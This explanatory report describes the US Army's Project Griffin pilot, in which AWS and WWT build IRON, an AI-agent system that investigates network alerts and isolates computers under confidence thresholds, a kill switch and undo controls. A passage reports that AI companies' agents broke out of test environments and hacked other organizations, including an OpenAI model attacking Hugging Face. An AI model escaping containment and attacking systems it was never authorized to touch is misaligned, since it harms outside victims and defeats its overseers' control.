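# Project Griffin: the US Army's pilot of AI agents for cyber defense

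## What is Project Griffin, and who is involved?

Project Griffin is a US Army pilot program to build AI agents that defend the Army's computer networks. In the last week of October 2026, the Army announced that it had selected Amazon Web Services (AWS) and World Wide Technology (WWT) to do the work. The pilot has a combined value of $2.6 million, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

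The companies are to build a system the Army calls the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It is meant to read alerts from the Army's network sensors, work out which ones point to a real attack, and respond faster than a human analyst could, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network.

### The two companies

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power, storage and software, including AI models, over the internet. It is the largest cloud company, according to CRN's *AWS Wins $581M Cloud Deal From U.S. Air Force’s Cloud One Program*. That $581 million contract is worth more than 200 times as much as Project Griffin, so AWS probably didn't join the pilot for the $2.6 million. It more likely hopes for a larger sale later, if the Army decides to use IRON widely, but this is a guess because neither company's press office immediately answered Harper's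 request for comment. AWS saw the problem early, because one of its executives attended the April 2026 Pentagon exercise that led to the project, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

WWT is a technology reseller and integrator. It buys equipment and software from many makers and combines them into working systems for large customers. Most of what outsiders know about its role in Project Griffin comes from a LinkedIn post by WWT area vice president Keith Linenberger, which Harper quotes. Linenberger wrote that WWT is working with Crogl, which sells AI software for security teams, to connect AI agents with the tools and data those teams already use.

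Some of the connections use application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to send requests to another. Others use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Linenberger called the work a prototype and compared it to similar work that WWT is doing for the Air Force. A sales executive's post is weak evidence, but it suggests that a good part of WWT's job is getting agents to work with security products that the Army already owns.

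### Who sponsors it, who buys it and who will run it

Three parts of the Army share the project, and their titles are easy to mix up.

Project Griffin's sponsor is Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* explains that the principal cyber advisor advises the secretary, who is the Army's civilian head, and the chief of staff, its top general, on cyber issues. The job ranges from budgets and readiness to strategy. Pugh's office hosted the April exercise and sponsors the Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems program (ARDS), a group of three fast-tracked efforts that includes Project Griffin. Pugh has provided most of the public explanation of the project's purpose.

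Other offices handle the purchasing, according to the August 2026 solicitation reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a base in Maryland, issued the solicitation on behalf of the product manager for defensive cyber warfare. That manager's office is under the project manager for cyber warfare, who belongs to a larger organization for intelligence and spectrum warfare. "Spectrum" means the radio spectrum, so the organization also handles work such as jamming. An Army project manager is responsible for developing and buying a family of related equipment, and a product manager is responsible for a narrower part of it. The project manager is Col. David Bergmann, whose office drives the pilot, Harper reports. The product manager is Wayne Sok, who told companies in August what the Army did and did not want from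 them.

The eventual user is US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which operates and defends the Army's networks under Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank. IRON is to work on the Army's portion of the US military's computer network, the Department of War Information Network (DoWIN), which many people still call by its older name, DODIN. Eubank said in October that Task Force Secure, a unit led by a lieutenant colonel, would run the new capability (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

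ARCYBER also builds its own agents. In April 2026 it set up a separate team, Task Force Lexington, which began with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians. By October, Lawrence reports, the team had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team (a military unit that defends networks) made up of AI agents. The task force trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and has gradually let them work inside the Army's network under human oversight. If Project Griffin succeeds, ARCYBER could have both its own agents and the contractors' agents on the same network.

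ARCYBER had also planned to pilot new AI tools in its internal testing lab before formal procurement, possibly in cycles of 30 to 90 days, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). A pilot here is a small trial that comes before any decision to buy on a large scale.

In the American military, one office commonly buys a system and another uses it. This means the people who write the requirements for IRON are not the people who will have to fix the problem if the software disconnects the wrong computer.

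### What happens to an alert

A security team's daily work starts with alerts, which are messages from monitoring tools that something on the network looks suspicious. The team handles each one in roughly three stages: detect, investigate and respond.

Suppose that a word processor on a soldier's laptop starts a second program, which contacts a server abroad that no one in the unit has used before. Detection occurs when a sensor on the laptop matches this activity to patterns associated with attacks and raises an alert. An analyst then investigates, checking whether the user had just opened an email attachment, whether other computers have contacted the same server, whether its address is on a list of known criminal infrastructure, and whether a technician had scheduled work for that hour. If the evidence suggests an attack, the analyst responds by isolating the laptop from the network, blocking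 the server's address at the firewall and resetting the user's password. A ticket in the team's tracking system records all this.

Detection is already largely automatic, and the Army wants IRON to take over much of the remaining work. According to the Intelligence Community News text, the system must isolate computers and block malicious traffic by itself, among other actions, and every action requires a ticket.

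Many alerts are false positives, meaning harmless activity that a security system flags as an attack. The laptop's second program, for example, might be a legitimate update tool that the unit installed last week. False positives make up a large part of an analyst's work, even with good sensors, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a sensor examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless events, it will still raise about 1,000 false alerts, so about 99% of the alerts an analyst sees will be false.

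When a person investigates alerts, a false positive mostly wastes time, although an analyst who has dismissed 500 alerts may dismiss the 501st too quickly. Once software can act by itself, the same mistake can take a working computer away from someone who needs it. This is why the solicitation's requirement that IRON tell real threats from false positives is so important, and it is probably the hardest requirement on the list to meet.

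### Scripts, agents and tokens

Security teams have automated some of their responses for years, mostly with fixed scripts, often called playbooks. A script follows rules that a person wrote in advance. For example, it might isolate a computer and open a ticket every time the antivirus program rates a file as malicious and the computer is not a server. Anyone can read the script beforehand and see what it will do, which is an advantage in a military network. But it can't adapt to cases its author did not foresee. The script in this example can't check whether the "malicious" file is on forty computers at once because the Army installed it there that morning.

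An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps to reach a goal, using other programs as tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given the laptop alert, an agent might first request the user's recent email records. It might then decide that the attachment looks odd, search for other computers that received it, find three, and choose what to do about all four machines. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, much as an analyst would, rather than following a sequence written in advance.

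Because of that flexibility, an agent may handle the same alert differently on two occasions, and no one can read through its possible behavior ahead of time as they could with a script. Designers often combine the two, letting a model investigate freely while fixed rules limit what it may then do. IRON appears to be a mixture of this kind, since the Army describes it as having preset thresholds and policies around an AI core.

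Agents also incur token costs. Language models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the companies that offer the models usually charge for each token the model reads or writes. An agent can use many tokens because the model typically has to read the whole record of the case so far at each step. Suppose an alert is 2,000 tokens long and each step of the investigation adds another 2,000. Over ten steps, the model reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 110,000. Providers often discount text the model has already read, so the cost grows more slowly than the token count. Still, using agents could be expensive on a network with thousands of alerts a day. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that Sok raised token costs directly with companies at a conference in August.

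### Why the Army says "SI"

The Army's October statements hardly use the term AI and instead use SI, which stands for super intelligence. Pugh spoke of "SI-enabled cyber defense capabilities" and "agentic SI", and Bergmann spoke of "SI solutions".

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies' press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing rules, contracts and grants. It defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, so the technology and the legal definition stay the same, as *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition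 for Congress.

The name is easily misunderstood because AI developers already used "superintelligence", typically to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The legal definition is far wider and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, which would include a spam filter. The White House argues that the new name better describes what current systems can do, but that argument is about the technology in general. An Army office would have to call IRON "SI" however well or badly the software worked.

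For Project Griffin, "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing, and the project's documents switched from "AI" to "SI". In August, before the order, the Army asked industry for "Agentic Artificial Intelligence" solutions for IRON. In October, it was buying "agentic SI" for the same purpose. Usage remains mixed across the government. Giella found both terms on federal websites in December, sometimes on the same page.

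### Timeline

- September 16, 2025: Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll hosts a tabletop exercise (a discussion of an imagined scenario) on AI, which leads to a set of AI projects called Project ARIA, according to the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future*.
- April 27, 2026: Pugh's office hosts a second exercise, AI TTX 2.0, this time on cyber defense, with 14 technology executives, according to the U.S. Army.
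- August 19, 2026: Pugh describes Project Griffin at the TechNet Augusta conference in Georgia and says that a solicitation will follow within days, as AFCEA reports.
- August 21, 2026: Lawrence reports that the solicitation is public.
- August 27, 2026: The deadline for companies to submit their first proposals passes at 5 p.m. Eastern time.
- October 12, 2026: Pugh says that the Army has chosen two companies from more than 100 submissions and will name them that Friday, Lawrence reports.
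- Week of October 26, 2026: The Army names AWS and WWT, more than a week later than Pugh had expected.

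## Why does the Army want software that acts as well as warns?

Army officials argue that their sensors collect more data than analysts can read, and that attackers who use AI now move faster than people can respond. AI already helps the Army notice intrusions, they say, so the slow part is what comes next, when a person has to investigate the alert and act on it. Wayne Sok, the product manager, told companies in August that the Army responds at "human speed" and needs "machine speed", Lawrence reported.

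All of this is plausible, but officials have offered few figures to support it. The best outside evidence concerns the attackers.

### Too much data to read

ARCYBER gathers its network data in a platform called Gabriel Nimbus. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, said the trouble was making sense of so much data quickly enough to use it (Garrett, 2026, *Speed as a Weapon*). Garrett describes petabytes of data, each a million gigabytes.

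Analysts' workload depends more on the number of alerts than on the volume of data, though, because they mostly read alerts. Software can turn a petabyte of logs into ten alerts or ten thousand, depending on its settings. When officials described the project, they didn't say how many alerts arrive each day, how many nobody opens or how long the rest wait, so outsiders can't judge how overloaded the analysts are.

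ARCYBER has also used other tools to work on the problem. In August 2025 its commander at the time, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, called the network data "ammunition" for about a dozen AI projects, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). By June 2026 analysts could question Gabriel Nimbus in plain language through two AI tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT. Brown said that these let one analyst do the work of many, and that soldiers spend less time searching for threats and more time deciding how to stop those the software has already found. Garrett is a staff sergeant writing for ARCYBER, so this account is partly publicity. But if Brown is right, the data problem is shrinking and work is building up at the next stage, deciding how to stop threats, which is where the Army wants IRON.

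### How fast are attackers who use AI?

On August 19, 2026, five federal agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued warning AA26-231A about attackers who were using AI to write their tools (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*). The warning concerns programmable logic controllers made by Siemens, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and assembly lines, so it does not prove that AI has sped up attacks in general.

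*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, reports that the attackers search for controllers that anyone can reach over the internet, then use AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies write that AI has "dramatically" cut the skill and time this takes, but they give no figures. They think the attackers are mainly scouting and practicing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also notes that most of the activity so far has been of this kind, rather than confirmed destructive attacks. Siemens said the attackers were not using any new flaws in its products, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to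 crack Siemens PLCs*.

This is good evidence that attackers use AI and that it saves them time, but weak evidence that human defenders are too slow, because even a slow attacker could break into a controller that is on the open internet with a default password. The agencies recommend mostly preventive measures: taking the controllers off the internet, installing the patches, tightening access and watching for odd behavior. Their list does not include software that responds by itself.

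Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a similar pattern across a wider range of attacks. In the last quarter of 2025, attackers got "productivity gains" from using AI to scout targets, trick people and write malware.

Other researchers test the AI models themselves. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave selected organizations early access so they could secure their software. Anthropic claimed large improvements in both finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and exploiting them, for example by working out exactly which input will let an attacker take over a program. The research group Epoch AI checked each claim against the public evidence.

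Mythos Preview was clearly a big step forward in exploiting vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks (standardized tests) into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

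The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's program came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch concluded that the practical gain was unclear because earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities.

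If models like this became widely available, Epoch wrote, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. But Eubank told reporters in April that it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster and that the question was where AI should be free to act, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The two views are compatible, because if the Army can't patch quickly enough, more attackers will get in and it will need a better way of dealing with them.

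Still, most of this evidence is about what happens before a break-in, and IRON's main job starts after a sensor has noticed something. The most useful measurement for the Army's argument would be how quickly an AI-driven intruder moves from one computer to the next on a defended network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closest to measuring this, with simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long chain of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on these simulations. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in one of them in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the model got through multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks much faster than a human would, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed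 against well-defended systems.

Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute date the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025 (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*). By August 2026, several AI companies had disclosed that their own agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. In one incident, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Lawrence reported that Sok called this incident a "reality check" because nobody had intended the attack, whereas adversaries would attack deliberately.

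AI makes attackers faster and lets some people carry out attacks they could not have managed before. It is much less certain that AI already makes attackers faster than a competent human team on a well-run network. The Army may not want to wait for proof, since Eubank said in April that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, according to Axios.

### Is response really the bottleneck?

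Pugh told reporters in April that the Army was "fantastic" at using AI for detection and now wanted agents that could also respond, according to Breaking Defense. In August he praised Panoptic Junction, an AI capability that dates from the Biden administration, for how well it identifies potential threats. ARCYBER also has 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" that search the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. That count seems to include both AI agents and human teams, so it doesn't show how much of the searching AI does.

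The people who praise the Army's detection are responsible for it, and they have not said how many attacks it catches or how many false alarms it raises. Both rates matter to Project Griffin because a fast response can't stop an attack the sensors missed, and responding to a false alarm does harm. Outside research doesn't make up for the missing figures, since only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index deals explicitly with defense, and it tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attacks, not whether it can stop them.

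Even if detection is as good as Pugh says, whether response is the bottleneck depends on where the time goes. In an invented example, a sensor raises an alert within a minute, the alert waits 50 minutes in a queue, an analyst investigates it for 30 minutes, and isolating the computer takes another 10. Software that only isolates the computer would save at most 10 minutes. Software that also picks up the alert at once and investigates it could save most of the 90 minutes after the alert. With delays like these, a quick way to disconnect computers would not be enough, which is why the Army is asking for agents that can investigate.

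Some of the delay may not come from analysts. At the April exercise, Eubank distinguished human speed and machine speed from "organizational speed", according to the U.S. Army. An analyst might know within five minutes that an intruder controls a server, then wait two hours for permission to shut it down because another unit depends on it. An AI agent would wait just as long unless someone changed the rule requiring permission. In August, Eubank said that humans were still responsible for all risk and that ARCYBER had not let any agent take on risk of its own. The Army's response is therefore slow partly because it has chosen to keep people involved, which it has good reasons to do for now.

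Pugh acknowledges that people disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but he told Breaking Defense that "it has to be more advantageous for defenders" (*Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*, 2026). That sounds more like what the Army needs than a finding.

### From Project ARIA to AI TTX 2.0

Before turning to cyber defense, the Army held Driscoll's first AI exercise in September 2025. It brought together about 15 chief executives whose companies were worth more than $15 trillion in total, according to the U.S. Army. The exercise led to Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence). David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary of the Army, leads the project, according to *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026).

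ARIA had three lines of effort: getting AI models to units in the field, automating the Army's planning and budgeting, and managing supply chains with AI. None concerned network defense. But Pugh's office borrowed ARIA's method of putting executives in a room with a hard problem, picking a few ideas and pushing them quickly.

The second exercise, AI TTX 2.0, lasted half a day in April 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organization, designed it and helped moderate it. The scenario was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific that had grown into a cyberwar against US military networks. The imagined enemy used AI to launch waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses and came faster than human defenders could handle.

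The organizers gave the participants two problems: how to develop AI agents that would improve cyber defense across all of the Army's networks, and what to do about the weaknesses of the networks themselves. The networks mix many kinds of equipment, include old systems and have been modernized at different rates. Project Griffin mostly addresses the first problem. The old equipment will still be there when IRON arrives, and it could make IRON's work harder because an agent can only act through tools that the equipment supports.

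Axios published the fullest list of participants: AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Wiz, Veria Labs, Mattermost Federal and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Two more participants asked officials not to name them, which brings the total to 14. The Army gives the same figure, and AFCEA reported that Pugh did too at a conference in August. Lawrence, reporting on the same conference, wrote that Pugh said 15. That figure most likely confuses the participants with the roughly 15 chief executives in the first exercise, and 14 is better supported.

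Eubank said he came away with 19 points to think about or improve, none of them a product. The one he stressed to reporters was that the Army had to decide how much risk it would accept from AI agents. He also mentioned the workforce and the way the Army is organized.

The Army planned to move promising tools from its 30-to-90-day pilots to operational units soon afterward. Breaking Defense reported that two cyber defense units would test the tools first, while Axios wrote of fielding "two potential units" of tools. Breaking Defense's version makes more sense. Project Griffin has moved more slowly than the plan suggested. Six months passed between the exercise and the announcement of AWS and WWT, although ARCYBER may have tried other tools in the meantime.

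### What a seminar can and cannot show

AI TTX 2.0 was a seminar in which each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and then officers and officials asked questions. Nobody ran software against an attack or tried to simulate the cyberwar move by move, and the exercise gave no definitive answers, according to Breaking Defense.

A discussion like this can still be useful. The Army heard what companies already sell, which may save it years of developing something similar. Eubank learned that many of the executives had struggled with the same problems as the Army, which suggests that military bureaucracy isn't to blame for all of them. Participants in a seminar can also discover that no one has decided who may authorize an agent to disconnect a server.

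The exercise can't show that the Army needs agents, because its scenario assumed the need. The organizers told participants that the enemy was faster than human defenders, which left more automation as almost the only answer. The guests also had something to gain, since many of their companies sell AI or cyber defense, and one of them, AWS, later won part of the pilot. Their advice may still be right, but agreement among 14 vendors is weak evidence that the Army should use more AI.

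A more demanding format would have included an opponent. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a tabletop exercise that CSIS held in July 2026 for members of two House committees. The members played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The opponent in such a game can surprise the players, but the game still tests the players' decisions. To test whether a defensive agent works, someone has to run it on a realistic copy of a network while someone else attacks that network.

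### ARDS and its three efforts

After the exercise, Pugh's office set up ARDS to act on what it had learned. Harper calls the program ARDS, Breaking Defense calls it "ARDCS", and AFCEA calls it "ARDIS", but all three clearly mean the same program, since they describe Project Griffin as part of it.

Pugh said that the exercise had produced between 17 and 20 ideas worth pursuing and that his office had cut them to three. Eubank's count of 19 points falls within that range, but the two lists may differ, because Pugh's ideas were capabilities or efforts and Eubank's points included no products.

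The Army has explained Project Griffin the most fully of its efforts. Another effort builds on Panoptic Junction, which is overseen by Al Mollenkopf, science advisor to ARCYBER's commander. Pugh wants Panoptic Junction to act on the threats it finds, much as Project Griffin aims to. He also wants it to use what he calls "agentic deception agents".

Pugh didn't explain the deception part to Breaking Defense, but security companies use the term for AI that feeds attackers false information. Defenders might set up a fake server full of worthless passwords. No legitimate user has a reason to open it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and an attacker's AI agent could waste hours on it. Axios reported that the April exercise covered ways to lure and manipulate enemy agents. This effort would also explain Pugh's October statement, quoted by Harper, that the Army would use AI tools to "detect,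 divert and deceive" attackers. He was probably describing ARDS as a whole rather than promising that IRON would do all three.

The remaining effort, which Pugh calls "purple teams", uses AI agents to assess the security of the Army's own network and of its vendors. In cybersecurity, a red team simulates attacks, a blue team defends against them, and a purple team combines the two so that the defenders learn from each attack. Pugh said in August that the three efforts were at different stages and that he wanted monthly updates on each, with the people who could remove obstacles present.

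Project Gatekeeper is probably separate from this vendor-checking effort. It uses AI to scan the code that companies want to put on Army networks, with the goal of approving it in minutes instead of months, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, heads the project, and officials planned to start it on October 23, 2026. Lawrence doesn't connect it with ARDS or Pugh's office. The work also differs, since Gatekeeper checks software before the Army lets it in, while the purple teams are to examine how well vendors or the Army protect their systems.

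## How is the system meant to turn an alert into an action?

IRON will sit between the sensors that raise alerts and the security tools that can act on them. The Army's August solicitation, as presented by Intelligence Community News, describes IRON as a "context filter", meaning software that examines the circumstances of an alert before any tool acts on the network. IRON is supposed to take in the alert, gather context, assess whether the threat is real, compare its confidence in that assessment with a threshold, send a command to a security tool, and record its actions in a service ticket.

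### From sensor to ticket

Alerts come from many products, each with its own format and often its own name for the same computer. Before IRON can investigate an attack, it has to match alerts that concern the same machine, such as a firewall alert about an address and an antivirus alert about a laptop. The Army wants it to do this in "near real-time". Officials haven't said which feeds IRON will read, but Gabriel Nimbus is an obvious candidate because Garrett describes it as the Army's primary system for defending its networks, monitoring user activity and hunting intruders.

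Context means the facts that an alert leaves out, such as who uses the computer and what the unit needs it for. Each fact should make an attack look either more likely or less likely. AI agents will presumably do most of their work at this step.

Most of this chain was already in the design of Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a project that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA) started in 2014. IACD's *Baseline Reference Architecture* (2016) describes software that receives an event from a sensor and enriches it, for example by checking whether anyone has seen the same file before. A "decision-making engine" then picks a response, and other software translates it into commands for particular devices. The designers wanted "dial-able" automation, so that a network's owner could hand over more decisions as trust grew.

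The 2016 engine followed policies people had written beforehand. If no approved response fitted the case, it could look for one from an outside source, and some policies might require it to bring in a person. IRON's main novelty is its use of AI between the alert and the response. The Army is still looking for automatic response ten years later, which suggests that the overall design was not the hard part.

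The Army wants IRON to analyze context before it acts. In a scenario from NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, a guide for military organizations, an alert about strange network traffic triggers a playbook that isolates the device, scans it for malware and notifies the security team. The scenario mentions gathering context only after those steps. Analyzing context first should prevent some mistakes, but it gives a real intruder a little more time.

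### The tools that carry out the commands

To disconnect a computer, IRON will send a command to a policy enforcement point, an existing security tool that carries it out. NSA pairs these tools with policy decision points, which determine what the rules allow. For example, if someone tries to open a military database from an unmanaged computer, the enforcement point sends the request to the decision point, which denies it, and the enforcement point blocks the connection. IRON would work much like a decision point, but would respond to suspected attacks as well as apply access rules. Because IRON would use existing tools, the Army wouldn't have to install another program on every machine.

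Lawrence reported that the solicitation gives two examples of these tools, Tychon and Microsoft Defender. Both work on endpoints, which are devices such as laptops and servers. Tychon's maker describes it as a platform for searching, monitoring and fixing every endpoint in an organization. Administrators might use it to find and repair every computer with a certain flaw. Defender began as antivirus software, but Defender for Endpoint also detects and responds to attacks. The Army's endpoint security suite already includes Defender for Endpoint, according to *Army Endpoint Security Solution AESS 2.0* (2025), a brochure from ECS, the contractor that runs the suite. The Pentagon's network agency has also built a round-the-clock monitoring service on Defender for Endpoint, as Probst (2025) explains in *DISA launches advanced endpoint detection for cyber defense in Endguard*.

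Lawrence reported that IRON's commands will cover seven functions at first, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The solicitation also gives isolating computers and blocking malicious traffic as examples, though blocking traffic may be the same function as the firewall blocks. Neither Lawrence nor Intelligence Community News names the remaining functions, of which there are at least three.

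The actions might resemble Defender's own commands. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists running an antivirus scan, restricting which programs may run, and isolating or "containing" a device. Defender can also disable a user's account. Any of these would fit IRON, but this is a guess based on what Defender can do.

Patching stands out among the known functions because it permanently changes the software on a machine, unlike a firewall block, which contains an attack temporarily. The same system will therefore have to handle actions with very different risks.

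### Zero trust and open interfaces

IRON will operate under zero trust, a security model that assumes intruders are already inside the network. It checks requests wherever they come from, whereas in the older model a user who got past the outer firewall could often reach much of what lay behind it. NSA recommends denying access by default and granting only what each role needs, and its rules apply to "non-person entities" as well as people. IRON's agents would presumably count as such entities, so an agent that isolates workstations shouldn't also be able to read email.

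Zero trust could also make IRON's actions more precise. It divides a network into small segments with enforcement points between them, so IRON might close one path to a server and leave the others open. But the Pentagon and the services have not finished adopting zero trust. They have given themselves until the end of fiscal 2027 (September 30, 2027) to reach what they call "target level" maturity (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*), and IRON could easily arrive before then.

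The Army also wants IRON to use open (published) API standards. If the Army later replaced Defender with a rival product, it should then have to write only one new connector. WWT and Crogl's integrations belong to this part of the system.

Older tools may not meet the standard. NSA tells military organizations to list their interfaces, find the ones that don't comply, and either replace them or approve a documented exception. Each exception could require custom work to connect IRON to the tool.

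### Thresholds and the kill switch

According to Lawrence, Army and Pentagon administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine how strongly IRON may respond. Different thresholds make sense because some mistakes do more harm than others. As a hypothetical example, blocking one foreign address for an hour might require 80% confidence, and disconnecting a server 99%. The Army hasn't published any actual figures.

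"Confidence" can mean different things. For Defender's automatic containment feature, Microsoft defines it as precision, or how often the attack is real when a detector fires. Microsoft keeps this at 99% or higher for containment actions, based on data from real use. An AI agent might instead write that it is 95% sure. That number is useful only if the agent is right about 95% of the time when it writes this, which the Army would have to check against cases whose answers it already knows. The accounts of the solicitation don't specify which kind of confidence IRON must use.

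The solicitation also calls for a "master kill switch" that can stop pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. Because the switch only stops pending actions, nobody will have time to press it if IRON isolates a computer moments after deciding to. It would be more useful against a large-scale error. For example, if a faulty sensor update made thousands of healthy computers look infected and IRON began isolating them one by one, an operator who noticed after the first fifty could stop it from isolating the rest.

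The "higher tiers" are probably the more disruptive actions, though this isn't clear. If so, small actions such as temporary blocks might continue after someone presses the switch.

### One alert, from login to release

This example and its thresholds are invented. At 2:10 a.m., someone logs in to a workstation in a supply office with a clerk's username and password. The clerk has never worked at night, and the login comes from another computer on the network. A sensor raises an alert.

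IRON opens a ticket and looks for context. The maintenance calendar shows no work that night. The login records show that the same account tried eleven other computers in the last five minutes and failed on all of them. Defender then detects a program on the workstation that copies stored passwords. IRON had estimated a 30% chance of an attack based on the login alone, because people sometimes work late. It now estimates the chance at 96%.

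The threshold for isolating an ordinary workstation is 90%, so IRON goes ahead. It looks up which tool controls the machine and sends Defender the command to isolate it. Defender cuts off nearly all of the workstation's traffic but keeps its own connection open, so analysts can still examine the machine remotely. By 2:12, IRON has added the evidence, its confidence, the threshold, the command and Defender's confirmation to the ticket.

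The computer the intruder logged in from also looks suspicious, but it is a server that forty people use. The threshold for servers is 99%, so IRON only adds a recommendation to the ticket.

An analyst reads the ticket at 2:25 and agrees. She disconnects the server and resets the clerk's password, because isolating one workstation doesn't stop an intruder from using a stolen password elsewhere. In the morning a technician removes the malicious program and checks the workstation. At 10 a.m. the analyst releases it from isolation, Defender restores its connections, and the ticket records the release.

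The same evidence could have come from a red team testing the network, which might also log in at night, try a dozen computers and copy passwords. An analyst who recognized the test would use the undo function at 2:25, and the supply office would have lost a workstation for 13 minutes when nobody needed it.

A two-minute response is realistic with current technology. Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after first detecting an attack. Even though the system is highly automated, deciding took 102 of those seconds and isolating the computer took only 12.

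This is a vendor's success story, and the response time is measured from detection. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the malicious file between 8:30 and 9:22, up to 53 minutes before detection at 9:23. However, its list of the attacker's techniques puts the opening at 9:23. The feature works only on workstations so far. It releases the computer automatically after a time, which limits the harm from a false alarm but could reconnect an infected machine if analysts are slow.

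### What "undo" can't restore

IRON must have an "undo" function that reverses the commands its agents have sent. Isolating a computer is easy to reverse because it cuts the computer's connections without changing its contents. Temporary firewall blocks and disabled accounts are also easy to reverse. Microsoft says security teams can undo every action Defender takes when it automatically contains an attack.

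Other actions change the machine. Microsoft's guidance on false positives lists several that Defender can take automatically, such as quarantining a file, stopping a running program or removing a scheduled task. Analysts can undo most of them. But restarting a program doesn't bring back unsaved work, and Defender can't always recover a file that it quarantined as a network threat, because it may no longer have the credentials to reach the file. No one can undo what an analyst does through Live Response, Defender's tool for working on a machine remotely.

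Undoing a quarantine can also restore too many files. One of Microsoft's restore commands, for files that an organization has chosen to block, brings back every such file that Defender quarantined on the machine in the past 30 days. An analyst trying to restore one harmless file could release several dangerous ones.

Patching is probably the hardest to reverse of the functions the Army has named. Administrators can often uninstall a patch, but if the patch stops a computer from starting, a remote command to remove it may not get through. Removing a patch that worked also reopens the security hole it closed.

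An agent's change can do harm before it is undone, even if the undo works perfectly. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's cyber defense command and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), gave a military example in September 2026, reported in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026). Stanton said that an infantryman under fire may have a radio at the far end of a network circuit, and that he could not accept the risk of an agent's change cutting it off. Restoring the link ten minutes later wouldn't help if the soldier had needed it in the meantime.

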